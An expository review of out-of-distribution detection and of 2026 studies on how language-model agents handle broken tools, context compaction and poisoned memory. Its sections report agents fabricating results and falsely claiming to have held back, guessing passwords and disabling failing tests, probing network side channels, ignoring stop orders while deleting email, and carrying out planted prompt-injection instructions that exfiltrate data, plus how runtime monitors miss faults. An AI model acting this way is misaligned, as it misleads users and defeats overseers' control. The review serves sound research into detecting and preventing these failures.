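A *cumulative-sum test*, which statisticians developed for factory inspection in the 1950s, can detect small but lasting changes. It keeps a running total *S* and updates it after each image:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the latest score, rescaled so that normal scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the allowance *k* each time keeps the total near zero in normal conditions. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit *h*.

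Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 5, and a lens is slowly fogging up. Scores of 0.9, 1.4, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 would not look alarming individually, but they bring the total to 0.4, 1.3, 1.1, 2.2 and then 2.9. If the scores follow a bell curve and the fog raises their average from 0 to 1, the cumulative test takes about 10 images to raise the alarm, while a plain threshold of 3 takes about 44. At ten images a second, that is one second instead of more than four. The cumulative test also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 930 normal images compared with one every 740, though at this speed both would still give one within a couple of minutes. A higher *h* would make false alarms rarer but delay the real alarm.

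### When the guarantees fail

The figure of 930 assumes that the scores are independent, but neighbouring video images are nearly identical. Suppose a car passes under a harmless but unusual bridge, and ten images in a row each get a score of 1.1. The total reaches 6 and sets off an alarm. A single bridge can cause this run of high scores, whereas independent scores would produce ten in a row of at least 1.1 only about twice in a billion tries.

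Correlation also makes a set of recorded scores less informative than its size suggests. If the correlation is 0.9 between scores one image apart, 0.81 between scores two images apart, and so on, 1,000 images give about as precise an estimate of the average score as 53 independent ones.

Drift in the input conditions can cause false alarms. A threshold set at midday may produce many of them at dusk, because the designer didn't record evening conditions.

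| Promise | If neighbouring images are correlated | If conditions drift |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of normal images raise an alarm | Holds on average if the designer used one image from each of many journeys, but alarms come in clusters | Fails |
| At most 5% of normal journeys contain an alarm | Holds if the journeys themselves are comparable | Fails |
| About 930 normal images between false alarms in the cumulative test | Fails | Fails |

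Designers can deal with correlation by choosing *h* from whole recorded journeys instead of using the formula for independent scores. Drift is harder to fix. The detector could keep updating its baseline, which would handle dusk, but the baseline might then also adjust to a lens that gets slightly dirtier every day. Separate thresholds for day, night and rain avoid this if the car can determine which one applies.

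### What learning theory rules out

Better scores may not solve the problem completely. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They called the task learnable if a single method approaches the best possible error rate as it gets more examples, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

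If those combinations are unrestricted, no method can do this, partly because the same input can sometimes be either familiar or unfamiliar. In an extreme case, the two kinds of data look exactly alike. A detector that accepts everything then makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, but every detector is wrong half the time on an even mixture. The best rule depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be determined from the training data.

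Fang and colleagues proved that, even without such overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn to detect inputs unlike their training data only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than 10^362,000 possible colour images of just 224 by 224 pixels, so the result gives little practical reassurance.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can work, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. This fits the better results on many far shifts. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of their paper, proved similar limits for AUROC.

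In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) replied that existing theory was too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They showed that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition, called non-uniform learnability. Broadly, this definition allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case, instead of requiring one limit that covers them all. Detection is then learnable in more cases, but a designer who doesn't know which case applies may not know when there is enough data.

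### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues make a more practical objection. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and scores based on features measure whether it represents the input in an unusual way. The network can label an unfamiliar input confidently and represent it in the usual way, in which case both kinds of score can miss it.

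In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones when they contain several objects and the right label is unclear. Logit scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also failed, classifying over 92% of the examples from two other datasets as familiar at the usual 95% threshold.

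One reply is that larger networks learn more features, including some that their original task did not require. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes helps. But even with the largest network they tested, a classifier with access to both familiar and unfamiliar examples still had an error of over 5% on a hard test where the two kinds of images were similar. Existing scores did worse because they did not isolate the useful features, which differed from one kind of unfamiliar image to the next.

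The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues are more encouraging about the features. When they gave a vision-language model the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it missed only 6% of their difficult images. Without those names, it missed 51%, even with a list of likely look-alikes written by another AI model. The model's features therefore contained most of the necessary information, but the model also needed a list of what to look for, and nobody can write a complete one for an open road.

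Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs has a similar weakness, because it works best when later unfamiliar inputs resemble those examples. It can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a varied set of outside images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. They argue that a system should often cope with a mild change instead of flagging it. For example, a car that can drive well in light rain doesn't need to raise an alarm whenever the road is wet.

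### Unfamiliar inputs and failing tasks

An unfamiliarity score is only an indirect measure of whether a system is about to fail, which matters more in the middle of a task. Harmless changes can set off alarms, as a new towel colour did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Conversely, a car's frozen camera might keep sending a familiar picture of an empty road while the car approaches a lorry, and each image would get a low unfamiliarity score.

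The 2016 baseline paper treated detecting mistakes and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks. A test needs to label a mistake on a familiar image differently from a lucky correct answer on an unfamiliar one. *One Model, Many Behaviors* therefore also measures how well detectors separate unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones and from misclassified familiar ones.

Detectors such as SAFE and ReAP address this problem by learning from robots' successes and failures. A new towel colour won't necessarily trigger them if attempts with it still look successful, and they can catch a clumsy grasp of a familiar cup. But they need examples of failure, and because they are neural networks themselves, they can also make errors on unfamiliar inputs, as ReAP's weaker results on new tasks suggest. An unfamiliarity score could therefore be used to flag when the failure detector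 may be unreliable. A robot might slow down when the input is unfamiliar and stop when the failure detector also raises an alarm, though this would help only if the two did not fail on the same inputs.

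## Do language model agents notice broken tools, and do they then stop?

A language model agent works largely from the text its tools return, and text from a broken tool can look normal. A *loud* fault produces an error message, such as a timeout or a refusal of access. A *silent* fault produces a result that looks valid but is empty, incomplete, out of date or false, like the old exchange rate that the tool kept repeating. In experiments from 2026, agents usually found clear evidence of a loud fault within a few steps but often kept working long afterwards. They also based later work on many of the bad results from silent faults, sometimes after questioning those results in their reasoning.

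### Errors and incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks, such as adding up revenue from a set of records. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had eight tools, including a file reader, a database and a calculator. The researchers injected one of nine faults into each run and made sure every task had another route to the right answer.

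Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, even if it had calculated that value correctly from bad data. For example, one agent received only half the rows of a table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

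| Injected fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The figure for incomplete data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in the result in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they got misleading partial data, 19.8% when they got an empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data were unavailable.

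Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on them. In 91% of runs with incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. The results fit poorly with another possible explanation, that agents invent answers after many failed retries. When faults were lasting, agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs with three or more retries of a visibly failing call, compared with 20.7% of runs with at most one. This doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest, because the low-retry group includes every run in which no call visibly failed.

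Written reasoning seems to reduce fabrication. When the agents acted without a chain of thought, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, although the share of correct answers barely changed. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission. The instruction didn't help when data was incomplete (38% without it, 40% with it), presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

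### A second model as a monitor

The same researchers tested a runtime monitor that uses a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, such as to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. The second model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If the monitor rejects an answer, the agent can revise it once.

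With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The checks in code matter because an earlier version of the monitor, which only asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46).

The monitor helped much less with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Errors trigger the monitor, but incomplete data usually cause none, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs. Its final check also accepts a total calculated from half the rows, because that total matches the data the agent received. The agent and the monitor rely on the same faulty output, which makes this a common-cause failure.

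### Complete but false results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with tools that returned false results in the expected format. A web search gave a plausible but wrong answer to a factual question. A second AI model summarised a document and got one of its main claims wrong. A tool for running code multiplied or divided every number by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

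When the agents received this false content, they included it in their final answer in 68% of search runs, 40% of summaries and 36% of calculations. More capable models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) still adopted about half of the false search results.

Adopting a tool's result isn't always a mistake, since searches are meant to supply information the model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore separately analyzed questions that a model could answer correctly without tools. On these questions, false search results replaced the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 34% for false calculations and 27% for false summaries. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after a false search result.

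Even here, trusting the tool can be reasonable. Suppose a model gets 85% of calculations right unaided, the average in this study, and a code tool is wrong once in 1,000 uses. In 1,000 calculations, the two will disagree about 150 times because the model is wrong and about once because the tool is. An agent that always sides with the tool will almost always be right. Trusting the tool is harder to defend when its result is wildly wrong, but the agents also adopted about a quarter of the results that were wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101. They could easily have exposed the fault by asking the tool to print 2 + 2, since it affected every number.

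When the agents adopted a false search result or calculation, they warned the user in only 4.2% of cases. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models. When these models adopted a false result in a calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73% of the time. They had often detected the problem but still passed on the wrong number without a warning.

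A simple classifier using the activations of three models could also distinguish correct calculations from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 99.3%. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the fault, even when the models did not use it in their answers.

Six of the models adopted 40% of false calculations when a tool call returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions differed in other ways, including access to tools, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

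Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their adoption of false results from 40% to 30% for calculations and from 75% to 70% for searches. Accuracy barely fell when the tools worked. Extra training helped little. The most consistent method reduced one model's adoption of false search results by 4.7 percentage points, but also lowered its accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points.

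In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that benefited from working tools could do worse when the tools persistently returned misleading results than when they received no evidence and relied on their own knowledge. An attacker who plants false content in an agent's context or memory also exploits the agent's trust in the information it receives.

### Acting without the decisive record

A tool can mislead an agent by leaving out a fact, even when everything it returns is true. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) describes such cases, in which the missing fact, such as a spending limit or a list of programs that depend on a running service, changes what the agent should do.

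Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested how agents respond to this kind of silent fault. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks that require an agent to establish certain facts before taking one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted 37–45 percentage points less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in 46.5–53.5% of the runs without it. Adding a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

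The agents were more cautious when the requester said the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. They acted in 6 to 10 of the 43 runs, compared with 20 to 23 without that claim. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with what they can see than to missing evidence alone.

Agents do much better when they only have to judge whether an action should go ahead. Three agents judged correctly at least 95% of the time, but completed no more than 52% of the same cases correctly when they had to investigate and act themselves. Some of this gap is expected because a live run has more steps that can go wrong. But across the ten combinations of model and harness in the main experiment, agents acted before they had the required evidence in 37–67% of the runs in which they attempted a single action. Testing only an agent's judgement can therefore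 make it look much safer than it is.

### Do larger models cope better?

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The researchers collected fault reports from 1,774 public MCP projects and injected faults in similar proportions. About 71% were error messages, 19% were wrong or invalid results, and the rest were delays or missing replies.

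The experiment covered 25 tasks, each run three times with both models, in three agent frameworks and under three conditions, for 1,350 runs in total. In the 450 runs with faults enabled, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also completed slightly fewer tasks (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though this difference could be due to chance.

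This is limited evidence about the effect of model size. The two models belong to one family and did about equally well without faults, and the results are uncertain enough that size could have a modest effect in either direction. The score also measures how well an agent completed the task, not whether it noticed the fault, so an agent that reported a broken tool could score badly. One agent that ignored its tools and did unit conversions from memory scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

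Other results are mixed. The larger models in Yang's tests generally adopted fewer false results, but not with every tool. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of Kaynar's runs, compared with 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but DeepSeek-V4's rate rose to 27.2% when the data were incomplete. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a specialised neural network, and agents built on stronger models adopted its output more completely.

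### Errors that hide a success

An error message can be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines actions that succeed even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. An agent that sends a payment, sees an error and tries again may pay twice. The paper proposes wrapping the tool in a small program that checks whether the action has already taken effect before the agent retries.

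Some services prevent duplicates by attaching a key to each request, so that a retry with the same key doesn't repeat the action. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a small change in wording can affect whether an agent uses the right key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when a second, unnecessary key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made the right choice every time.

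### Enough evidence to stop

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after they have enough evidence that they can't continue alone. They added 12 kinds of obstacles to 102 software repair tasks. Six kinds, such as write-protected files or a missing package that the agent can't install, require outside help. Three prevent the agent from testing its work but still allow a useful repair, two clear after a retry, and in one the bug is already gone.

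The researchers ran eight models for up to 80 steps per task, producing 19,371 runs. The models were two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Sol), two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each lasting obstacle, they wrote rules for what counts as sufficient evidence. With write-protected files, for instance, the agent must have had an edit refused and also either checked who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions.

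When the obstacle needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. Only 20.3% ended the run within ten steps, and 34.0% continued to the limit.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that only the system administrator could change. By step 5, it had seen who owned the folder, and its attempts to make the edit and change the folder's permissions had been refused. It kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and ran out of steps. Other agents guessed passwords or tried to read protected credentials. Among runs with lasting obstacles that needed outside help, these unsafe requests occurred in 18.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs and in about 4% or less of every other model's. All the unsafe requests that the researchers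 detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence of the obstacle.

The rules establish what evidence the model had in its context, but not whether it drew the right conclusion. However, agents often had to run a diagnostic check to get that evidence, and those that later asked for help almost always described the obstacle fully. At least in those runs, the delay came between diagnosing the problem and acting on it.

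### Adding a way to ask for help

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an escalation tool. Calling it ends the run and sends a human a ticket that describes the obstacle, the evidence and the help the agent needs. The table shows the results for obstacles that needed outside help.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
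| Runs that ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The effect varied greatly between models. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit even without the tool, but with it they stopped sooner, after 2–4 further calls instead of 10–11. The smaller Qwen3-Coder submitted a ticket in only 19.7% of runs.

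For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness that recognised patterns of evidence and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On 102 new tasks, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The agent could continue when an accepted escalation led to the obstacle being removed, and the share of blocked tasks it solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor barely affected its success on tasks without obstacles.

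The escalation tool also led to some premature handoffs. In ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up without making any repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though this may be partly due to chance. *ComplexMCP* (2026) also found models treating recoverable faults as permanent, so making agents stop more readily won't fix every failure.

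An AI judge rated 74.1% of the tickets sufficient for a person to act on immediately. Nearly all identified the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully explain what the agent had already done or tested.

### Stopping before a task and during it

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a wider range of reasons to stop. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

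Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but stopped correctly in only 59.1% of the others. The table gives the average pass rate across the 17 models for each reason to stop.

| When the reason appears | Reason to stop | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The available tools cannot do the job | 67% |
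| Before the task | Information is missing | 51% |
| Before the task | The request is ambiguous | 39% |
| Before the task | The stakes are too high | 36% |
| Before the task | The requirements conflict | 33% |
| During the task | A critical tool fails | 56% |
| During the task | A new risk emerges | 55% |
| During the task | Pieces of evidence conflict | 28% |

On average, agents stopped correctly about as often during a task as before starting it (46% and 45%). The kind of problem mattered more. Agents handled a failed tool twice as well as conflicting evidence, which they could detect only by comparing results. On tasks whose normal version the model completed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped correctly every time a critical tool failed, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 31% of cases.

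In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to stop during a task, it had already seen the reason to stop in a tool result. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back, which is especially dangerous because the user may not check for damage. In another 17.8%, the agent did no harm but did not say that it had stopped or why.

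### The agent that tried 847 times

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an extreme case of persistence. The model had to answer a simple question using a tool that runs computer commands, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, using increasingly unusual workarounds. It tried to write the output into file names, open network ports and send information through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. It also wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment.

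The workarounds show that the model had noticed the problem, even though empty output is a silent fault. It eventually drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer, so it doesn't seem to have fabricated a result. But it handled the fault badly, because more attempts through the same broken tool were unlikely to help, and some of the workarounds tried channels that had nothing to do with the question.

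Anthropic also tracked patterns in the model's activations that it associates with emotion concepts. The "frustrated" pattern peaked during the early failures, the "desperate" pattern built up over the later attempts, and the "sorry" pattern rose as the model worked on its apology. This timing doesn't show that the patterns made the model persist, and a single transcript can't show how common such behaviour is.

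Newer models may handle some of these situations better. According to Anthropic, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. But the company also found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks.

### Why agents keep going

Chen and colleagues blame this on training that rewards completion. Suppose a model earns 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Stopping earns 0, while trying again might earn 1. Unless training penalizes extra steps or rewards stopping honestly, continuing never earns less than stopping.

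*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a training method in which all the actions in a run share the credit or blame for the final result. The method can therefore penalize retries in a failed run, even ones that work. This may discourage some persistence, but it doesn't teach a model when to stop.

None of these studies tested the training explanation directly, for example by training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for stopping. AgentAbstain provides some indirect evidence. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. Stopping can evidently change separately from the ability to complete tasks, which would make sense if it depends on training, but Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

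There is better evidence that agents persist because they haven't been given a clear way to stop. Chen and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with and without the escalation tool, and the models persisted much less when they had it. However, agents without the tool could already end a run and mark their work as unverified, and the tool came with instructions to hand over lasting problems. Explicit permission to stop may therefore explain part of the improvement. The lack of a clear way to stop also can't fully explain persistence, since the smaller Qwen3-Coder rarely used the tool.

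Persistence can also be sensible when faults are often temporary. In Kaynar's experiment, temporary faults cleared on half of all retries, so at least one of three retries would succeed seven times out of eight. In the reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, 91% of faults were permanent. The share is probably lower in everyday use, because people are more likely to report a fault that doesn't go away. But temporary faults are a poor explanation for the 38.9 further calls that Chen reported, because the agent made them after it had evidence that it needed outside help. None of the experiments varied how often faults cleared to see whether agents adjusted. Such a test would also help in setting a stopping rule.

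*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested a more mechanical explanation in small language models. After a call failed, its text in the context made every model tested more likely to write the same call again, even though the models could read the error message. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was the worst option, because it restored the context that had produced the failure. The paper doesn't establish whether the repetition effect occurs in the largest models. It wouldn't fully explain the 847 attempts, since Claude Mythos Preview kept trying new things.

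## Can an agent recognise that its context or memory has been corrupted?

An agent can judge its context only by reading it, and a missing instruction leaves no text to read. Planted text is visible, but once the agent has rewritten it as its own note, the note may look like any other memory. In experiments from 2026, agents often acted on corrupted context, and most seldom told the user about hostile messages unless asked to. The protections that worked best did not rely on the agent noticing a problem.

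### An instruction lost in a summary

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, described how OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, had started deleting her email. In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. But the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. When a context approaches its maximum length, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Yue said this summary had left out her instruction.

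Her screenshots show that she told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, while it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

This is one person's account, and the extent of the damage is unclear. Goldman wrote that the agent had deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored the later orders. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but did not know whether she had missed one.

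Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar task 100 times with gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent never deleted an email without approval. After compaction, when sent a message such as "continue", it made unauthorised deletions in 30 sessions. The summary kept the approval rule in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 2 of those sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

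Repeating the rule in the next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional email and spam.

### Which rules disappear

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect in seven models that were given a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked to break it. No model broke a rule while the full context was available, but after the context was compacted into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of runs. In a closer analysis of five of the models, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped.

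Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, three different agents broke the rules in 7–13% of runs. When DeepSeek-V4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it, they broke the rules in 33–93% of runs. GLM-5.1's rate rose from 7% to 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's summary instead of its own. An agent that follows rules reliably can therefore still break them if another model summarises its context badly.

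Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules the most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not reading out secret keys. Models often follow these general rules without being told.

Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns. These omissions occurred even though the model was explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73.

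Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints that people had given coding agents in real sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what to build from its files, but the other instructions may exist only in the conversation.

The loss of rules during compaction is easy to overlook because task performance may not suffer. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier barely changed task scores. Lost rules don't explain every violation, though, since cheating in these experiments began before the first compaction.

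After compaction, an agent can usually tell that it is working from a summary, even if it can't tell what is missing. It could treat this as a reason to ask before deleting anything. The harness can protect the user's rules more dependably by storing them separately and adding them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues built a tool that does this and kept over 90% of the rules, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. Chen's version brought violations back to 0% and added only about 47 tokens (small pieces of text). Both approaches still need a way to recognise which sentences are rules.

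### Old errors and outdated notes

False text that stays in the context can also do lasting damage. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that in an ordinary conversation, a model rereads all its earlier replies, and nothing marks the wrong ones.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared, across 14 combinations of model and dataset, ways to undo the effects of conversational pressure that had pushed models towards wrong answers.

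| Remedy | Combinations that returned to normal |
|---|---|
| The user retracts the false claim, or an instruction tells the model to start afresh | 2 of 14 |
| The model verifies its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces it | 12 of 14 |
| The harness deletes or cuts off the false part | 14 of 14 |

Asking the model to check itself therefore did little while the misleading text remained. Deleting it worked every time, but in practice someone first has to know which text to delete.

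Saved notes can also contradict each other. Many memory systems mark an outdated note as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves a history for audits. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by giving each a withdrawn rule and its replacement. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. None of the systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both rules and always ranked the withdrawn one higher. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

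The agents received only the text of each note, without its date or status, so they could see that two notes conflicted but not which was current. An agent can still stop and ask in this situation, but agents in AgentAbstain handled conflicting evidence worse than any other reason to stop. Shen and colleagues built a filter that checks notes before the agent reads them. It withholds a note if the memory system shows that it is invalid or if it clearly conflicts with its replacement.

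### How a web page becomes a trusted note

In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions for an AI system into material it will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. A language model receives this material as text alongside the user's request, so it may follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Memory poisoning can extend the effect to later sessions, when the original material is no longer in the context.

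*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example of memory poisoning. While researching a task, an agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the content in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list.

The agent's paraphrase kept the instruction but left out that it came from a stranger, which was clear on the original page. The note contains only the agent's own wording, so rereading it cannot restore the missing information. Taking notes, condensing them and recalling the relevant ones are all things the agent's designers wanted it to do. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that agents that readily save and retrieve notes perform better on long tasks but also give attackers more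 openings.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulated documents led GPT-5.5 to store a false memory in up to 99.8% of tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories designed to influence its actions. Agents that retrieved such a memory took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied email assistants in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In one example, an attacker sent a message falsely claiming that a colleague's address had changed, so the assistant later sent the colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five agent designs, about 98% of the planted content entered memory, and the attack later took effect about 60% of the time.

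### MemoryDojo: one poisoned result, many later tasks

In *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues traced planted instructions through five memory systems. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. The agent starts each task with a fresh context plus whatever its memory system retrieves. In most tests, the researchers added a hostile instruction to one tool result during the first task, then let the agent continue normally.

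The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one type of work. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain instruction and the second is for an instruction that another AI model had revised repeatedly to make it more effective.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks where memory returned it | Later tasks where the agent carried it out | Runs with at least one such task |
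|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

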